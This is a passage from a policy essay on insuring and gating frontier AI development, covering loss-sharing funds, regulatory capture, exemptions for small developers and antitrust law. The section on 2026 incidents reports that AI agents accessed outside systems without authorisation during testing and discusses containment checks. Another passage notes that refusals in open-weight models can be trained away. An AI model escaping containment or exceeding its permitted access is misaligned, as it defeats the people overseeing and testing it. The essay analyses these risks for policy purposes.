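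Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to insure than computer networks. Companies have little reason to publicise AI failures, and when a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out. Mass unemployment and the destruction of the planet cannot be insured. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests now. In cybersecurity, the US federal government did not pass a broad reporting law until 2022, twenty years after California required companies to disclose breaches of personal data.

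Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, partly using data from cloud companies, and have agreed on some protections to require, including multi-factor authentication. AI models are also cheap to test until they fail, which nobody could do with a working reactor.

Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers paid out 32.4% of what they collected in cyber premiums. He takes this as a sign that insurers price the risk well overall, although by his own guide a figure below 40% suggests that they charge too much. The figure shows that insurers stayed solvent, which Schwarcz and Wolff never disputed, but insurers can make a profit even when their customers are careless.

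Trout's last reply is that a crude premium still rises as a company grows, so it would slow the whole industry even if it didn't reward individual precautions. The effect on the largest developers would probably be small. A $2 billion policy with a 10% premium would cost $200 million a year, about 0.15% of the $131 billion that Anthropic reportedly has on hand. A crude premium would also cost a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo that generally favours insurance, warns that the careful developer would in effect subsidise the careless one.

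The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Trout and two colleagues at his company concede that insurers can't effectively encourage good behaviour until they can model a technology's risks accurately. In earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, Schwarcz accepted that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses. Cyber insurance is therefore strong evidence against a broad requirement that thousands of businesses insure their use of AI. It is less informative about a single insurer with five customers, which could inspect each of them closely but would have even fewer claims to learn from.

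### Banks that shared one another's losses

American banking offers a more direct test, because some banks shared losses while others nearby did not. Eight states set up deposit insurance between 1909 and the 1920s, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *An Antebellum Lesson*. The states acted at different times, and each law covered only some kinds of bank, so *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) could compare insured and uninsured banks in similar conditions.

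*Stealing Deposits*, a Cato Institute research summary, reports that state deposit insurance increased risk. Depositors had kept banks cautious by threatening to withdraw their money, and they stopped once a state scheme promised to repay them. When farm prices rose during the First World War, insured banks took more risk and competed hard for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. The money flowed most strongly to insured banks in the counties that gained most from the higher prices, and the banks lent most of it out. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insurance systems collapsed and left depositors with losses.

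An AI fund would probably remove less outside discipline than deposit insurance did, because bystanders, such as patients in a hospital that loses power in an AI-assisted attack, have no deposits to withdraw from the developer in the first place. But business customers can choose between models, and they might ask fewer questions about safety if a fund promised to pay for accidents. A developer could even use its membership to win customers, as the insured banks did. The study also shows how a boom can hide a fund's weakness, because the members look healthy until they all get into trouble at once. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI, because AI catastrophes, unlike bank failures, are too rare to count.

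Earlier loss-sharing schemes worked better when the member banks could control one another. Before the Civil War, Michigan, New York and Vermont had insurance funds that member banks paid into. State officials supervised the banks but had limited powers, and the banks could do little about a reckless member. In Indiana, Ohio and Iowa, the surviving banks were directly responsible for a failed bank's debts, and a board with a representative from each bank could restrict what any member did.

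*An Antebellum Lesson* describes a study in which the economist Warren Weber found that both kinds of scheme protected creditors well but neither prevented panics. Member banks failed somewhat more often than other banks, so sharing losses did not make banking safer overall. The schemes that made members bear most of one another's losses controlled moral hazard best.

This is the closest historical parallel to residual liability among AI developers, and it suggests that liability should come with the power to intervene. It is unclear which of the two mattered more, because the mutual schemes had both. With only six states, local differences in law or farming could also explain part of the result. Bankers were also judging a business they understood, whereas an AI developer may not know how dangerous its own model is, let alone a competitor's.

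Calomiris and Kahn's *Cooperative Arrangements for the Regulation of Banking by Banks* proposes that modern banks form voluntary groups to police and insure themselves. A similar group of AI developers would share SAFA's weakness, because its members could leave.

### Nuclear plants and rare accidents

People who think insurers can improve safety often cite nuclear power. American plants now have fewer than a tenth as many critical safety incidents as they once did, while producing more energy. Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But federal regulators and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also inspected the plants over the same period, and the memory of Three Mile Island made operators careful. The fall in incidents shows that this combination worked, or at least didn't prevent the improvement, but it doesn't show how much any one inspector contributed.

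Trout also cites workplace injuries. After American states made employers clearly liable in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machines could account for some of that fall. Factories also had enough injuries for an insurer to see within a year or two whether a new machine guard worked.

When accidents are rare, an insurer has to rely on its own estimate of the risk. Trout reports that nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, while a government study put it at 1 in 20,000. For 80 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies one incident every five years, and the government's implies one every 250. The insurers were much closer. But insurers have done badly with dangers they had not thought about. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly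 well with COVID-19, while companies that insured businesses against interruptions had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

An AI mutual would need a very long time to prove that its inspections worked. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and inspection would cut that to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 61% without inspection and 78% with it, so ten quiet years would be weak evidence that inspection works. The mutual would need to learn from smaller failures and near misses, which happen more often but may have different causes.

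### Clearinghouses under stress

Some scholars think clearinghouses encourage risk, even though clearinghouses have far more data than an AI fund would. Yadav (2013), in *The Problematic Case of Clearinghouses in Complex Markets*, argues that sharing losses subsidises members that take more risk, and that members check one another less because they expect the clearinghouse to do it. They come to depend on information from outsiders who have interests of their own.

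An AI mutual could have the same weakness. If all five members relied on one team of inspectors, a mistake by that team would go unnoticed at all five, and a member with doubts about a rival might assume the inspectors had already looked into them. Yadav argues from incentives and doesn't measure how much extra risk members take. She is also writing about credit derivatives, which are contracts that pass on the risk of a loan going bad. A clearinghouse that guarantees these contracts has no legal right to supervise the borrower, but an AI mutual could avoid that problem by writing inspection rights into its policies.

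Roe (2013), in *Clearinghouse Overconfidence*, doubts that clearinghouses remove much risk from the economy. When a clearinghouse takes a failed member's collateral, it protects its other members but shifts the loss to the failed member's remaining creditors, who may be less able to bear it. An AI fund would similarly protect victims partly at the expense of the developers' lenders and suppliers, including the data-centre companies that had built capacity for those developers. That is fair if those companies profited from the risk, but it could spread the damage.

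Roe's other objection is more serious for AI. Sharing losses works when one firm fails for its own reasons, but in 2008 many large institutions lost money on the same kind of mortgage investment at once. A clearinghouse could make such a crisis worse by concentrating risks that had been separate. A fund shared by a few similar AI developers would have the same weakness.

*Margins as Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Kubitza and Oehmke, 2026) makes Roe's point more precise. In its model, sharing losses is enough when only a few members are fragile. When more are, the survivors can't absorb the losses and begin to fail too. The clearinghouse can then do better by demanding collateral early, in amounts that weak members can't pay. Those members default while their contracts still have some time to run, and the clearinghouse passes the contracts to healthier firms. If too many members are fragile,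 even this doesn't fully protect the market. The paper cites Einar Aas's failure at Nasdaq as an example of a default that followed a margin call.

A demand for collateral after a bad test could likewise force a weak AI developer to stop operating, but healthy firms might not be willing or fit to take over what it left behind. Someone would have to keep the failed developer's models secure, and a competitor might be more interested in using them than in protecting them.

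### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accessed external computer systems without authorisation while the companies were testing or training them. These incidents show that an entry gate would have to cover training and testing. They don't prove that a gate would fail, because no law at the time required these developers to pass an entry test.

| Measure | When it applies | What it might have changed |
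|---|---|---|
| Customer check at the compute provider | Before a large training run | Almost nothing, since these companies are well known and own their data centres or work closely with the owners |
| Permission for each training run | Before and during training | It could have required secure conditions for training and tests |
| Minimum capital | Before the company gets a licence | Very little, since these companies would have passed most such tests |
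| Test before release | Shortly before the public gets the model | Too late for an incident during training or early testing |
| Insurer with the right to inspect | Throughout development | It could have made secure test conditions a requirement for cover |
| Shared fund | After the damage | Compensation for the outside victims, but no prevention unless members also inspected one another |

Requiring permission for training runs looks better for these incidents than in most of the debate about compute. A regulator could have set the same containment rules for every large run without predicting what the model would be able to do. That makes it less important that, as critics usually point out, the amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

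An insurer could also inspect containment before it knows how to price AI risk. An engineer can check whether a test machine has a route to the internet, whether the agent holds passwords it doesn't need, and how quickly staff notice when the agent leaves the test environment. Containment is similar in this way to multi-factor authentication, which cyber insurers eventually began to require. It could also go wrong in the same way, because a company may honestly describe a test as isolated when one wrong setting has left a connection open. The inspector would therefore have to try the connection rather than rely on the company's description.

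It is less clear that an insurer would act. If a break-in caused $20 million of damage, a developer with $131 billion could cover it with 0.015% of its money, and the claim might fall below the policy's deductible. In a fund with five equal members, each would lose $4 million, too little to make any of them rebuild its testing system. Such an incident is serious because of the damage the same failure could do with a more capable model, which an ordinary claim doesn't include.

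A mutual could deal with this by treating any escape from a test as a major event, whatever the damage, and warning the other members the same day. If the first developer to find such a problem had been required to tell the others, they could have checked their own systems before the same thing happened to them.

Incidents at four leading companies also suggest that the weakness was common to the industry. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on peers, because members tend to write standards they can already meet. Outside experts or public officials would need enough votes to set a standard that every member was failing. A shared weakness would also make negligence harder for a victim to prove, since a developer could argue that its tests were no less secure than anyone else's.

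### Harm that money can and cannot repair

The 2026 incidents mostly involve harm that money can repair. A company whose systems an agent has entered needs to investigate, rebuild its servers and make up for lost business. It can calculate these costs, and a developer or a fund can pay them. Letting developers take some risks makes sense for such losses, as long as they pay for the results, because payment can restore the victim to roughly its earlier position.

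Money is less help to someone whose medical records have become public, and it can't bring back the dead. But courts award damages for both harms, so the prospect of paying can still make a developer careful. This incentive applies only up to the amount that the developer, its insurer or its rivals could be made to pay.

No capital requirement or fund would deter a developer from risking an existential catastrophe, since nobody would be left to collect the money. Trout accepts that spreading the risk works poorly for catastrophes. He values insurance against them for the inspections, risk models and safety rules that insurers would pay for in advance. These measures could also make an irreparable disaster less likely, but only if it has the same causes as accidents the insurer expects to survive.

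Containment is one such case, because an agent that can leave a test environment could cause a small loss or an enormous one. If a model helps someone design a new disease, there may be no smaller incident beforehand, so an insurer would have no claims or near misses to act on and prevention would depend on the entry gate.

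## Who is kept out, and what it does to competition

An entry gate that stops dangerous models can also keep out harmless competitors, because small companies have less money for the required tests, insurance and capital. Some critics of the 2026 proposals suspect that the largest developers would welcome that effect.

### How each part weighs on a small company

Let R be a company's yearly revenue, K the costs that stay the same whatever its size, and t any charge set as a share of revenue. The part of its revenue that the gate takes is

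(K + tR) ÷ R = K/R + t.

Only K/R, the fixed cost of compliance divided by revenue, depends on the company's size. Suppose testing, record-keeping and legal advice cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 40% for a company with $50 million. A flat contribution to a shared fund would also take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, unlike a contribution proportional to revenue.

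| Yearly cost | Share of $50 billion in revenue | Share of $50 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, $20 million | 0.04% | 40% |
| Premium of 8% on a $300 million insurance policy | 0.05% | 48% |
| Flat fund contribution, $400 million | 0.8% | 800% |
| Fund contribution of 1% of revenue | 1% | 1% |

A contribution set by risk could favour either small or large companies. A start-up would pay little if its product were narrow and well monitored, and would rightly pay a lot if it were careless. But an inspection costs roughly the same at a small company as at a large one, so even a risk-based charge has a fixed part.

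A minimum capital rule is harsher because it excludes anyone who can't raise the sum. Suppose a start-up's model has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a rich developer's model has a 1% chance of causing the same harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year from the start-up and $1 billion from the rich developer, but a $40 billion capital requirement would exclude only the start-up.

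Waiting also costs a small company more. During a 30-day review, a large developer keeps selling its older models, while a start-up with one unreleased product and monthly costs of $20 million loses $20 million. The customer check at the cloud provider is the least burdensome part, since the provider carries out most of it.

Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in compute, so compliance costs are no meaningful barrier. For a company that has raised $2 billion from investors, $20 million is only 1% of that sum, even if it is 40% of revenue. This is a good answer for companies that train frontier models from scratch, but it doesn't apply to a company that refines someone else's model for a few million dollars, or to capital requirements in the tens of billions.

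Unclear rules add further costs. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) told American antitrust agencies that a small company facing an expensive investigation may rationally abandon a lawful activity. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but its point holds because legal advice is largely a fixed cost, which is a greater burden for a small company.

### The capture argument

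The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a lot to each of a few companies, so they will spend heavily to get it. The cost is spread across millions of customers, who each lose too little to organise against it. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

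If five AI developers share a $100 billion market equally and a newcomer would take a tenth of it, each stands to lose $2 billion of revenue a year, a hundred times the $20 million compliance cost. A developer could therefore profit from supporting an entry test even if the test made nobody safer.

The founders of an industry body could shape such a test in several ways. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning SAFA, and they could write standards around their own way of working. For example, a company that runs its model on its own servers could easily follow a rule that every developer must monitor its users, but a company that publishes the weights could not. Thomas would have laboratories lend staff to the committees that write audit rules, which would bring in expertise but also give the laboratories influence. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay the evaluators, which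 Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls a conflict of interest.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the capture argument in September 2026. He said the AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. President Trump had objected the day before on nearly opposite grounds. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Stigler would answer that industry leaders ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

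A developer that fears a catastrophe and one that wants fewer rivals could ask for the same licence, so the terms they propose are better evidence than guesses about their motives. Anthropic's June framework would exempt developers below its revenue and research-spending thresholds, which would be an odd choice if the company wanted to burden start-ups. But the rules would begin to apply just as a challenger became large enough to be a serious competitor.

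Thomas accepts that capture is a risk but notes that the companies already lobby in private. A supervised body would at least move some of that influence into a public process, where would-be competitors and their investors could object to a rule before it took effect. In his more detailed July design, independent directors would outnumber those from the industry. That majority protects small developers only if the independent directors can judge for themselves whether a test is necessary, which is difficult when most of the experts work for the companies being examined.

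In the Cato Institute paper *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes several specialised testing bodies and argues that they would help competition. The developer of a single-purpose model could skip irrelevant tests, which would lower its fixed cost. It would also be harder for one group of companies to dominate several bodies than a single one.

### What happened in other gated industries

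Airline licensing in the United States is a clear case of a gate that kept competitors out. Stigler observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938, despite many applications. The board could refuse a safe applicant because it thought the market didn't need another airline. After Congress removed that power in 1978, new airlines entered quickly, while a separate agency continued to regulate safety.

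The record for stockbrokers is less clear. Finra had about 5,000 member firms when it was formed in 2007 and has just over 3,000 now. Rising compliance costs probably pushed some small firms to merge or close. But stockbrokers already had to belong to Finra's predecessor, so compulsory membership did not cause the fall. The 2008 financial crisis and cheap online trading also hurt small firms, and some brokers became investment advisers, who answer to other regulators. Customers didn't obviously suffer from having fewer firms, because large brokers cut their commissions on share trades to zero in 2019.

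In American derivatives markets, most customers reach a clearinghouse through a futures commission merchant. The number of these companies fell from roughly 150 before the 2008 crisis to about 60 by the early 2020s. The government began to require clearing for many swaps (contracts to exchange payments, often based on interest rates) in 2013, but the number of merchants had already been falling for years, and low interest rates were reducing what they earned on customers' collateral. New bank capital rules also made clearing more expensive to offer. Compulsory clearing brought the surviving merchants more business but raised the cost of serving it, so the count alone cannot show how much of the decline the requirement caused.

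Both financial examples suggest that a gate can speed up a decline that has other causes, and AI has far fewer companies to lose. If four of ten frontier developers merged or gave up, the remaining six would have more power over prices and be less able to absorb a loss together.

### Exempting small developers

Frontier AI laws usually exempt companies below a certain size. California imposes its fullest duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies that pass the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds. The European Union has no revenue test. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and places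 extra duties on its developer.

The table applies these rules, along with Anthropic's proposed framework, to four imaginary developers that earn all their revenue from AI.

| Training operations and yearly revenue | Full duties in California and New York | EU duties for systemic risk | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶, $50 million | No | Yes | Only if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
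| 2 × 10²⁶, $5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 10²⁵, $5 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 × 10²⁴, $5 billion | No | Not automatically | No |

The weakness of a revenue test is that a start-up like the first developer, with rich investors and few customers, can train a frontier model and still avoid the main duties. ARI's blueprint would cover more of these companies because it counts money spent on training. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs an assumed $2 an hour, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations costs about $111 million, just above ARI's limit of $100 million a year.

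Thresholds matter more as the duties they trigger become more expensive. The yearly audit that Illinois will require, for example, is mostly a fixed cost. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would base audits on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that a new version of the bill would override only state laws weaker than its own. A developer could then face a federal audit and stricter rules in several states, and the combined cost would be hardest on companies just above a threshold.

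A fixed threshold also penalises growth. If the gate costs $20 million a year and applies above $500 million in revenue, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million has to pay about 4% of its revenue. A gradual charge avoids this jump. If the company paid 4% of its revenue above $500 million, up to the full $20 million, it would pay $4 million at $600 million in revenue and the full amount only at $1 billion.

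Someone still has to pay for the rest of the test. Suppose five large developers and ten small ones each need $20 million of testing a year, for a total of $300 million. If the five large developers paid all of it, each would owe $60 million, which is 0.12% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue. Thomas's April plan would fund the industry body from fees paid by the laboratories. The charge on compute providers in his July design would spread the cost more widely, since everyone who rents compute would pay roughly in proportion to use. That is fair to small developers, but customers who will never train a dangerous model would also pay.

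### When dangerous capability becomes cheap

Exempting small companies assumes that they can't build the most dangerous models. That assumption weakens as the same capability takes less compute each year. A small company may eventually train a model that a large developer could not have released without passing a test. Small companies are also the least likely to be able to pay damages if something goes wrong.

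A law could deal with this by exempting small developers from charges but not from tests. Every developer above a low threshold might take a short screening test, and only models with worrying results would go on to the full examination. For a company with $50 million in revenue, a $200,000 screening would cost 0.4% of revenue. Large developers could pay for any further tests. The regulator would still need to know that the developer existed. Customer checks at cloud providers could help, but only if the threshold for them were lowered, which would mean checking many more customers.

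The fund also needs a rule for accidents at exempt companies. If large developers had to cover these accidents, they would be paying for companies that nobody had fully inspected. The government already fills a similar gap in coverage for small nuclear reactors, and Congress could reasonably do the same for AI companies it exempts.

Publicly funded compute could also help those the gate keeps out. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot programme for researchers since 2024, and California's frontier AI law started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $56 million, so a $500 million programme could pay for only about nine. Public compute is therefore unlikely to create many rivals to the largest developers. The money would do more good if universities used it to test existing models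 and check whether the entry tests measure anything useful. Independent directors and regulators would then have a source of expertise outside the industry, which is the best protection against tests that mainly suit the companies that wrote them.

### Openly released models

Every part of the gate is hard to apply to companies that publish their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it privately, so the developer earns little or nothing from most users and can't see what they do. A company that keeps its weights private can block suspicious requests, but such safeguards are outside the model, and a downloaded copy doesn't include them. Training an open model to refuse dangerous requests is no substitute, because a user can cheaply train the refusals away, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

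It is unclear who should pay into a fund for such a model. One option is to charge the developer at release. If a model had a 0.1% yearly chance of enabling $10 billion of harm and remained in use for five years, the expected harm would be $50 million. A developer that gave the model away might have no revenue from it to cover a fee of that size, so it would probably keep the weights private or stop work. That might be the right outcome for a dangerous model, but the fee would also discourage useful ones, because their benefits go mostly to people who pay the developer nothing.

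Another option is to charge the companies that host the model and sell access to it, since they have revenue and can monitor use. A contribution of 1% of that revenue would take the same share from small and large hosts. But a criminal who ran the model on a private machine would contribute nothing, and the hosts would pay for misuse they could not prevent. A charge on rented compute would reach some private users, but not those with their own chips.

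The fairest division seems to be to charge hosts for harm done through their own services and cover the rest with public money. Taxpayers would then be subsidising open models, which may be worthwhile because start-ups and researchers use them without depending on a large developer. The subsidy makes sense only if someone tests the model before release, because a later penalty cannot undo the release.

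A gate that applied only to closed models would delay access to dangerous capabilities only briefly. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified to Congress that foreign models were 4 to 6 months behind American ones, compared with 12 to 18 months in the past. If a developer withheld a closed model because it was too good at breaking into computers, an open model might match that ability within about half a year.

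Meserole attributes part of the change to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A White House official said the Chinese company Moonshot AI built its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Forum has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem because it represents several of the companies that lose customers to such copies. The British estimate, however, doesn't come from a competitor.

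Stopping all open releases would have a large effect on competition. A start-up that builds on an open model would have to buy access from a competing developer, which could raise the price or cut off access. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want lawmakers to avoid new regulators that are likely to concentrate power in a few companies. A rule for open models could meet that condition if it blocked the release of only those with a demonstrated ability to cause severe harm.

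### When competitors set the terms together

A private body such as SAFA, unlike a government agency, risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between rivals under the rule of reason, weighing their good and bad effects on competition, but condemn a few kinds without considering the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a joint pause in AI development could be one of those few kinds, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

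Entry terms that companies set jointly could also be illegal. Suppose Google, which both trains models and rents out compute, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to rent compute only to developers that have a SAFA certificate. A company that failed the test could call this a boycott by its competitors. It would have much less to object to if each founder only published its own test results in a common format.

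Safety is an unreliable defence against an antitrust claim. An American engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for customers. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the victims of a catastrophe would mostly be third parties. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

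Antitrust officials mostly think existing law leaves AI companies enough room to work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption. The companies have been less consistent. OpenAI said in September that it saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google, while Amodei wants a narrow one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers and some smaller technology companies. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

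Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different activities. Sharing details of an attack resembles the exchange of cybersecurity information, which the agencies approved in 2014 and Congress protected by law in 2015. Agreeing on release dates is much closer to what cartels do. Still, the legal risk seems to have discouraged some information sharing. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept Forum members from discussing how to counter distillation. Guidance from the agencies would help, but it wouldn't stop lawsuits by private companies or states.

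In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create a limited exemption. It would let companies exchange information and assistance about listed risks, such as theft by a hostile country, help with weapons, and loss of control over a model. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department. In any lawsuit, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and exclusively for safety. The Just Security article supports the bill, which its writers helped develop.

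The exemption for sharing information would not cover boycotts, price-fixing or exchanges of price and cost data. It would therefore not protect a group of developers that cut off an uncertified rival, and members of a loss-sharing fund could examine one another's finances only through an independent manager. The separate exemption for delays is looser. It does not repeat the ban on boycotts, and companies could argue that they refused compute to an unsafe developer to limit dangerous training. They would not need the department's approval, and the law would keep their notice secret, so the excluded developer might not learn why it had lost access. The department could go to court if the companies failed to prove their purpose or if their agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall, but not over harm to competition alone.

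A published notice and a duty to consider excluded companies would fix much of this. An older law, the Defense Production Act, already sets stricter conditions. The president can start a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence, but the attorney general must find that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably work. The agreement must ordinarily be public, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. The Trump administration has used this power for munitions and nuclear energy. Standards bodies can get weaker protection from a law on cooperative research, which limits damages and guarantees that courts judge them under the rule of reason. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing protections like these would only partly cover an agreement to slow AI development.

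Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill. An exemption would make it easier for developers to cooperate but leave them in charge of the terms. Felstead argues that if Congress wrote the entry conditions itself, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Congress could also borrow the European rule for clearinghouses, which may refuse an applicant only to control risk and must explain the refusal in writing. A start-up that was refused would then know what to fix, and a court could check whether the reason was safety.
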